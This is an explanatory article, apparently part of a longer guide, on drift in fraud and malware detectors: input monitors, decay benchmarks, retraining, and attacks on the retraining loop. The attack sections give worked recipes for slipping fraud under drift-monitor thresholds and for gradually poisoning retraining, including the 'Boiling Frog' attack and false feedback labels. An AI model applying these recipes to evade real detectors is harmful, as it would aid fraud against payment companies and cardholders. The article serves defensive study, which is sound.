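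because each round then shrinks the distance to that point by at least a factor of $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. A penalty that is convex but has no minimum curvature isn't enough. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least ½ and always 1 otherwise, so retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever.

A fraud detector that blocks all gift-card purchases could get into a similar cycle. Nobody disputes a blocked payment, so the new training data contain no gift-card frauds, and the next model lets these purchases through. The frauds return, and the model after that blocks the purchases again. The company can break the cycle by letting a small random share of suspicious payments through to learn their labels, though this allows some fraud.

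The theorem assumes that a given model always produces the same data, no matter when the company uses it. For a payment company, the shops and the thieves also change for reasons unrelated to the model, so the stable point moves. The version for limited data also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem explains why retraining sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't, but because of these limits a company can't use it to predict when its own detector will settle.

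### Monitoring the inputs

A company can compare this week's payments with the training data at once, because it doesn't need labels to do so. Two-sample tests check whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$\max_v \big|F_{\text{train}}(v) - F_{\text{live}}(v)\big| .$$

If 70% of training payments but only 60% of live ones are below 100, the gap is at least 0.10. With 50,000 payments in each set, a gap of 0.009 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test will flag changes far too small to matter. Testing 15 features every day at this level would also give about five false alarms a week if nothing had changed.

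The population stability index measures the size of a change instead. An engineer divides a feature into ranges and compares the share of payments in each range during training, $p_i$, with the share now, $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} .$$

Suppose 50% of payments used to be small, 30% medium and 20% large, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is

$$(-0.2)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} + 0\cdot\ln 1 + 0.2\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.102 + 0 + 0.139 = 0.241 .$$

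Common thresholds for a large change are 0.2 and 0.25, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about this one. The result also depends on how the engineer chooses the ranges, and it becomes infinite if a range is empty in only one of the two periods. Engineers usually avoid this by merging ranges or adding a small number to each share.

Neither monitor uses the labels, so neither can detect a change in $P(y \mid x)$ that leaves $P(x)$ the same. Even when concept drift changes the inputs, frauds may be too rare for the monitors to detect the change. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and every thief switches from small purchases to large ones. The shares go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 49%, 30% and 21%, and the index is 0.0007. That is too small to trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold, even though the detector might now miss every fraud.

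Harmless changes, however, can produce large values of the stability index. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez et al., 2026) measured how far the features of 858,859 Android apps had moved from their 2013 values by 2025. It used Jeffreys divergence, which is the same sum as the stability index. Harmless apps had changed more than malware, especially in how their functions call each other, probably because Android and common development practices had changed. A monitor of all incoming apps would therefore react mostly to ordinary software development.

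### Tracking errors and rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Tracking the model's errors would reveal concept drift, but it needs labels, which arrive late in fraud detection. The Fraud Detection Handbook's test week contains 385 frauds. At that rate, a detector whose recall fell from 80% to 50% would miss about 115 more frauds a week, or nearly 600 over a five-week wait for the first full week of labels.

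Early labels also overstate the detector's recall. Suppose a week has 400 frauds and the detector catches 200, which investigators confirm immediately. After a few days, cardholders have reported only 100 of the other 200. The measured recall is 200 out of 300, or 67%, but the true recall is 50%.

Labels can also change after they are assigned. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) rechecked the malware in *LAMDA*, their dataset of just over a million Android apps, and found that virus scanners now classified 5.2% of the 2017 malware as harmless. For most other years, the figure was below 1%.

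A company can also send inputs unlike the training data to a person instead of relying on the model. Haque and colleagues tried CADE, a method that uses a neural network to place similar apps close together. CADE divides a new app's distance from the nearest class by the typical spread of distances in that class, and marks the app as drifted if the result exceeds 3.5.

This method needs no new labels to flag an app, but it has the same weakness as the other input monitors. A fraud that looks like an ordinary purchase is close to the training data, while a customer's legitimate first furniture purchase may be far from it. CADE's F1 was 0.89 on an older dataset covering 2012 to 2018 but 0.44 on LAMDA, where it missed 47% of malware and flagged 17% of harmless apps.

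### Recent measurements of decay

Three recent benchmarks trained malware detectors once and tested them on files from later years:

| Benchmark and detector | Training period | F1 on files from about the same time | F1 on later files |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA (Android), LightGBM | 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 59.5% (2016–17), 47.2% (2018–25) |
| McNdroid (Android), LightGBM | 2013 | 91.6% (2014) | 40.3% (2016–17), 35.7% (2018–25) |
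| EXE-Bench (Windows), boosted trees on EMBER features | Up to 2017 | 99% | 78% (2019 to April 2022) |
| EXE-Bench (Windows), MalConv | Up to 2017 | 99% | 52% (2019 to April 2022) |

The McNdroid row uses only features extracted without running the app. The two Android datasets come from the same collection of apps and largely the same research group, so they aren't independent confirmations of each other.

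The Android F1 scores for 2018 to 2025 probably exaggerate the decay. LAMDA contains 46,355 malicious apps from 2020 but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025, and each year counts equally in the average. When malware is that rare, a few false alarms sharply lower the F1. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on the ratio of malicious to benign apps, and it still rose from 1.7% to 50.5% and then 64.1%. So the decay is real and severe, but it wasn't steady, since the detectors did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2017 and 2018.

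False alarms on LAMDA fell from 2.7% to 1.3% of harmless apps. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps behave more consistently over time, but McNdroid's later measurements indicate the opposite. A simpler explanation for both results is that new harmless apps may look different from old ones without looking like the malware of 2013. An operator who watched only the false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

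In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files. Their score for later files averages F1 over ten four-month periods and, unlike the AUT used in TESSERACT, gives more weight to periods with more files. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, matched the boosted trees on the first test but scored 26 points lower than they did on the later files. A company choosing between them on the first test would have had no reason to expect this gap.

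Some of the fall reported in EXE-Bench may have other causes. EXE-Bench split the original files at random, which can inflate the 99%, and took the later files from a different dataset with its own selection of malware. It dated the later files by a timestamp that malware authors can fake. The scores of the six detectors that held up best rose and fell from one period to the next, without a steady decline.

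Over a few months, a model's performance may decline only slightly. In *EMBER2024* (2025), LightGBM models remained accurate on files that first appeared one to twelve weeks after the newest training file. The model for Android apps, for example, had an AUC of 0.987. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), which studies drift in the same dataset, planned a second analysis on other data in case no drift appeared in those weeks.

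### What retraining recovers, and how many labels it needs

Retraining on new data is the usual remedy, but the result depends on which data is used. Haque and colleagues updated a neural network year by year and averaged its F1 over all the years in LAMDA. When they trained it only on the newest year each time, the average was 82.5% after 2024 and fell to 72.7% after 2025, a year with almost no malware. Mixing in a small store of older apps gave 80.6% after 2025, and retraining on data from all years gave 88.5%. These averages include years the model had already trained on, so they partly measure how well it retains what it learned and don't show how well it would detect next year's malware.

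Retraining on everything also used about 67,000 labelled apps a year. Selective labelling needs far fewer, because a program picks the new files whose labels should help most and analysts examine only those. Kamol and colleagues tested a method of this kind that Chen, Ding and Wagner published in 2023. Each month, it requested a fixed number of labels and updated the detector:

| Labels a month | Labels a year | F1, 2016–17 | F1, 2018–25 |
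|---|---|---|---|
| None (LightGBM, never updated) | 0 | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| 50 | 600 | 77.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 1,200 | 82.6% | 67.2% |
| 200 | 2,400 | 86.2% | 70.1% |
| 400 | 4,800 | 87.0% | 70.5% |

The first row uses a different model, so labels may not explain the whole gain. But on apps from 2014, LightGBM scored 91.6% and the updated detector with 50 labels a month scored 89.4%, so the later difference probably doesn't come from a better starting model.

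Most of the benefit came from the first 50 labels a month. Going from 200 to 400 labels a month added 0.4 points for 2018 to 2025, which is less than the variation between runs. If an analyst needs half an hour per app, those extra labels take another 100 hours a month for no clear gain. The method also matters, since CADE scored only about 20% on the same years at any of these label counts.

The cost and benefit could differ for a payment company. The experiment supplied each label in the same month the method selected the example, but a cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraud. An investigator can get an answer sooner by phoning the cardholder, so the company would have to divide a few calls a day between the payments most likely to be fraudulent and those whose labels would improve the model most.

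## How attackers exploit drift, monitoring and retraining

Monitoring and retraining protect a fraud detector against ordinary drift, but both depend on data that outsiders supply. A thief can attack where training data are sparse, evade the drift monitor or trigger it on purpose, and get his own payments into the data used for the next retraining.

### Attacks where the model has little evidence

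Suppose the payment company's training data contain only 20 payments above 1,000, none of them fraudulent. The detector will probably rate such payments as fairly safe, but with so few cases the true fraud rate could be as high as 17%. Once the new furniture shops bring in thousands of such payments a week, a thief who buys sofas with stolen cards no longer stands out.

The sofa thief uses a shift that the company caused. He spends nothing on it and leaves no trace before his first fraud, but he has to wait for a suitable change. Another thief might cause a shift himself, for example by making many small, honest purchases at a new shop until the company's software treats the traffic there as normal. He can choose the time and place, but the purchases cost him money and leave records that an investigator can find.

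The two cases also need different defences. The company can apply stricter rules to payments at newly added shops until it has enough labels, although this will delay some honest buyers. To stop a thief from causing a shift himself, the company has to limit how much one party's payments can change the model.

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how one attacker can add training examples that make another attacker's later attack easier. The added examples can increase the number of rare kinds of case, where models are less accurate and easier to evade. This argument combines separate earlier studies of poisoning and of rare classes.

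### Staying below the monitor's threshold

The population stability index barely reacts when 1% of payments move from the smallest size range to the largest (0.0007 in the earlier example), and thieves could go much further. With original shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, moving a share $x$ from the first range to the third gives

$$\text{PSI}(x) = x \,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.5}{0.5-x}\cdot\frac{0.2+x}{0.2}\right),$$

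which reaches the common threshold of 0.2 only at $x \approx 0.18$. In a week like the Fraud Detection Handbook's test week, that is more than 10,000 payments.

A more sensitive test, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, would also flag harmless shifts of the same size, so the company might do better to monitor each shop separately. Fifty frauds would go unnoticed among all the company's payments, but they would make up a quarter of the payments at a shop that handles 200. This would require thousands of additional tests, each of which could raise false alarms.

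Checking one feature at a time can also miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of all payments are large and half come from new accounts. At first all the large payments come from old accounts, and later they all come from new ones. The distributions of payment amount and account age stay the same, so a separate test on each feature detects no change.

### Changes that cancel out between two windows

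Many monitors compare recent data with an earlier reference period. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes such a monitor cannot detect even with unlimited data. Let $f(t)$ be the share of thieves' payments at time $t$, and suppose that payments arrive at a steady rate. The monitor misses the change exactly when $f$ has the same average in both windows of every pair $W_1, W_2$ that it compares:

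$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} f(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} f(t)\,dt .$$

A monitor that compares the last 24 hours with the previous 24 will not detect a pattern that repeats daily. For example, thieves who strike at 3 a.m. every night raise the average in both windows equally.

The researchers tested this on simulated streams of 1,000 points, with 500 runs per setting and a recent window of 100 points. They recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. A value near zero means that the monitor found the change, and the ranges below cover the middle 80% of runs:

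| Hidden pattern | Fixed reference, 100 points | Fixed reference, 150 points | Growing reference, from 100 points | Reference is the previous 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats regularly | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Irregular for 100 points, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.00 |

The monitor with the growing reference detected the repeating pattern, and the one with the sliding reference detected the other, so a company that runs both would detect both. Hinder and colleagues also show that detectors that look for any change within a single window don't have this weakness.

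The condition is harder to meet than it looks. If thieves start after monitoring begins, the windows just before and after the first theft have different averages. If the reference period contains no attack, its average is zero, and no later attack can match it. The thieves therefore have to be active when monitoring begins, or start so gradually that random variation hides the difference. Hinder and colleagues add that the attack patterns might be numerically unstable, so small deviations could reveal the thefts.

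### False alarms and wasted labels

Some systems respond to drift automatically. At the first warning, they start storing recent cases, and if the change continues, they replace the model with a new one trained on those cases. An attacker who can trigger the alarm therefore has some control over when the model is retrained and on what data.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) tested five drift detectors on 12 data streams, two of which recorded attacks on computer networks. The researchers mislabelled 5% to 25% of the cases at random, or inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 cases each. With heavy mislabelling, the accuracy of models that relied on these detectors often fell close to that of guessing. The artificial groups did more damage, and the researchers report that all five detectors eventually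 led to results worse than guessing.

That effect is surprisingly large, because 100 groups contain only 25,000 cases and the shortest stream has a million. It needs independent confirmation, especially since the study's robustness score is unclear. The formula measures a loss, but higher values count as better in the tables. As printed, the formula also can't give a value above 0.2 with five levels of attack, yet the tables contain values up to 0.95.

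Korycki and Krawczyk also built their own detector, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data and reduces the influence of unusual cases. It ranked first on every stream. But random mislabelling is closer to ordinary noise than to a planned attack, and they did not test an attacker who knew how the new detector worked.

Fake drift can also use up labelers' time. Suppose a malware detector requests labels for the 50 files that look most informative each month. If an attacker submits 40 strange but harmless files and the detector selects them all, analysts can label only ten others. Korycki and Krawczyk describe this danger but didn't measure it, because they chose which cases to label at random in their tests with few labels.

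*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) proposes detecting attacks by dividing the informative features between two models, one that makes the decisions and one that only checks them. An attacker who learns to imitate legitimate users on the first model's features will probably still look unusual to the second, so the models begin to disagree. In the paper's tests, disagreement jumped when the attack began and stayed fairly stable otherwise. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. However, the first model can't use the features reserved for the second, and the method stops working if attackers find out which features those are.

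### Poisoning a model a little at a time

A company that retrains its model every week gives an attacker a weekly chance to influence the model. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies this problem in a detector that monitors traffic between the main nodes of a large network. The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic without setting off an alarm.

The detector uses principal component analysis to find a few patterns that describe most of the normal variation in traffic. It splits each new measurement $y$ into a part $y_n$ that fits these patterns and a remainder $y_a$, and raises an alarm when

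$$\lVert y_a \rVert^2 > Q$$

for some limit $Q$. Before the attack, the attacker sends irregular extra traffic along the route he plans to use. The next training run then treats large variation on that route as normal, so a later flood leaves a smaller remainder.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured the effect on recorded traffic from Abilene, a 12-node American research network. The detector missed 4% of simulated floods when its training data were clean. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the attacked route for one week doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, half of the floods escaped detection. This gradual version, which the researchers call "Boiling Frog", is harder to notice because each week's model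 differs only slightly from the last.

A toy calculation shows what limits such an attack. Suppose a shop's honest payments average $\mu = 100$. Each week the company computes the average $m$ of the last week's payments and flags any new payment more than $d = 50$ above it. Thieves place a share $e$ of each week's payments exactly at the limit, so the program accepts them as normal and includes them in the next average:

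$$m_{t+1} = (1-e)\,\mu + e\,(m_t + d).$$

The average stops moving when $m_{t+1} = m_t$, which gives

$$m - \mu = \frac{e\,d}{1-e}.$$

With $e = 10\%$, the average settles 5.6 higher, and the limit rises from 150 to 155.6. With $e = 50\%$, the average settles 50 higher, and the limit rises to 200. This assumes that honest payments don't change and never exceed the limit, that the thieves know the limit, and that nobody later removes the thieves' payments. Averaging over all past weeks would slow the shift, but a continued attack would still raise the limit to the same level.

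The calculation also assumes that $d$ stays fixed. Many companies would instead set the limit at three standard deviations above the average and recompute both every week. If honest payments have a standard deviation of 16.7, the limit again starts at 150. But the thieves' payments now increase the standard deviation as well as the average, and with $e = 10\%$ the limit goes to 170, 186, 200 and 211 in the first four weeks and never stops rising. For a limit of $k$ standard deviations, this happens whenever

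$$e \ge \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

With a share of 5%, the limit would settle at about 171. An attacker who can influence the measure of normal variation can thus do far more damage. The extra traffic misleads the network detector in the same way.

Other studies also found that the limits on the attacker matter. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) summarises Kloft and Laskov's mathematical analysis of detectors that, as in the toy example, measure distance from an average. Kloft and Laskov found that an unconstrained attacker can succeed in poisoning these detectors, but that suitable external constraints make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. In *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), Kravchik and Shabtai found that gradual poisoning of neural networks that monitor industrial plants failed in some settings.

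All of these attacks took place in experiments or calculations. The Abilene traffic was real, but the researchers added the poisoning traffic and the floods themselves, so the results show how vulnerable the detector was, not how often such attacks happen.

### Labels that users supply

Users can also influence retraining through their feedback. When a payment looks suspicious, the company might text the cardholder "Was this you?" and use the answer as a label. A thief who has taken over the cardholder's phone number can answer yes. The company then approves the payment and trains its next model on a fraud labelled as genuine.

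The number of false answers thieves need depends on how many similar payments the company has labelled. Suppose the training data include 200 gift-card purchases from new devices, 20 of them fraudulent. If thieves make 200 more and confirm them all as genuine, the apparent fraud rate for these purchases falls from 10% to 5%. Those 200 payments would be 0.3% of a training set the size of the Handbook's, so a check on the overall share of suspicious labels would probably miss them.

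False complaints can make an honest shop look fraudulent. A dishonest shop owner might pay people to buy from a competitor and then report the purchases as fraud. If the competitor has only 45 other payments, all genuine, five such complaints give it a recorded fraud rate of 10%.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies published guidance on AI data security (NSA, 2025). They advise companies to retest a model whenever they add user feedback, and to protect that feedback as carefully as other training data. They cite no incident in which someone abused user feedback.

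Encryption and access controls can stop outsiders from changing an answer on its way to the company, but they don't show whether the sender was honest. The company could count only answers from devices the customer has used for months, or it could phone a random sample of customers to check. The device rule would produce fewer labels, and the calls would take investigators away from suspicious payments.

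### Protecting the retraining loop, and what it costs

A company can keep a trusted set of payments whose labels investigators have confirmed, and compare every new model with the current one on this set before using it. The drift monitor can use the same set as its reference. An increase of 5% a week looks small compared with the previous week, but after three weeks it adds up to 16% over a fixed reference. Legitimate changes in payments add up in the same way, so the company has to update the set from time to time, which takes investigators' work and gives attackers a chance to get their payments into it.

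Limiting each source's influence restricts the share $e$ in the toy example. The thieves' share must stay below about 2% to keep the average from rising by more than 1 when $d = 50$. But a limit per customer doesn't stop a thief with a hundred stolen cards, so the company also has to look for groups of related accounts. With a limit per shop, the model learns less from large, honest shops.

Before using a new model, the company can let it score live payments for a few weeks without acting on the results. By then cardholders will have reported many of the frauds, so the company can compare it with the old model on recent labels. Meanwhile, the old model keeps running and may miss more and more frauds.

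If the company deploys a poisoned model, it can roll back to an earlier version. This is quick if it has kept the old models and a record of the data behind each one, but the restored model will be out of date. After a gradual attack, it may also be hard to tell which version was the last clean one. The company also has to remove the poisoned payments from the training data, or the next retraining will recreate the problem.

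Robust statistics reduce the effect of extreme values without anyone having to identify the attacker. *ANTIDOTE* is the name of a modified network detector that replaces variance with a measure based on medians. The simplest such measure is the median absolute deviation,

$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i \big|\,x_i - \operatorname{median}_j x_j\,\big| .$$

Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on this detector and that, without poisoning, it performed almost as well as the original. In the toy example, if honest payments follow a normal distribution, thieves who control 10% of the data would raise the median by only about 2.3, however large their payments. The protection fails once they control half of the data. Robust methods can also fail to adjust to new honest behavior. If 10% of customers start buying furniture, a limit based on medians will barely move,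 and the company will keep flagging their purchases.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) tested other ways to protect a detector that is retrained on new data. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder, but lowering it too far would cause false alarms. Having the detector examine longer sequences of measurements also helped, and reduced its detection score by only 2–4%. The paper also proposes running two detectors, one with short sequences and one with long ones, so that an attacker has to poison both. Since either can raise an alarm, the company would have to handle false alarms from both.

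The NSA and its partners recommend keeping a signed record of where data came from and how it changed, which would help a company find poisoned payments and roll back. They also suggest combining several models and removing anomalous data before training. But removing anomalies wouldn't stop the thieves in the toy example, because their payments never exceed the limit, and a signature on a thief's payment only proves that the company recorded it correctly.

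The agencies also warn about collecting data at predictable times. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month, and an analysis they cite estimates that people could poison up to 6.5% of the site by making edits just before a copy. A payment company that collects its training data on the last day of each month has a similar weakness, because nobody has yet disputed the latest frauds, so they count as genuine. Leaving out the most recent weeks would prevent this, but the model would be trained on older data.

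The guidance covers poisoning and drift together. According to it, gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This may be right in general, since most gradual changes are probably innocent, but an attacker who knows the rule can avoid suspicion by poisoning the data gradually, as in the Boiling Frog attack. Innocent changes can also be abrupt, as in one of the agencies' examples of drift, where a data field switches from miles to kilometres.

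The source of a change is often better evidence than its speed. If payments at a shop have slowly grown, an investigator can check whether the increase comes from hundreds of unrelated customers or from a dozen accounts opened in the same week.
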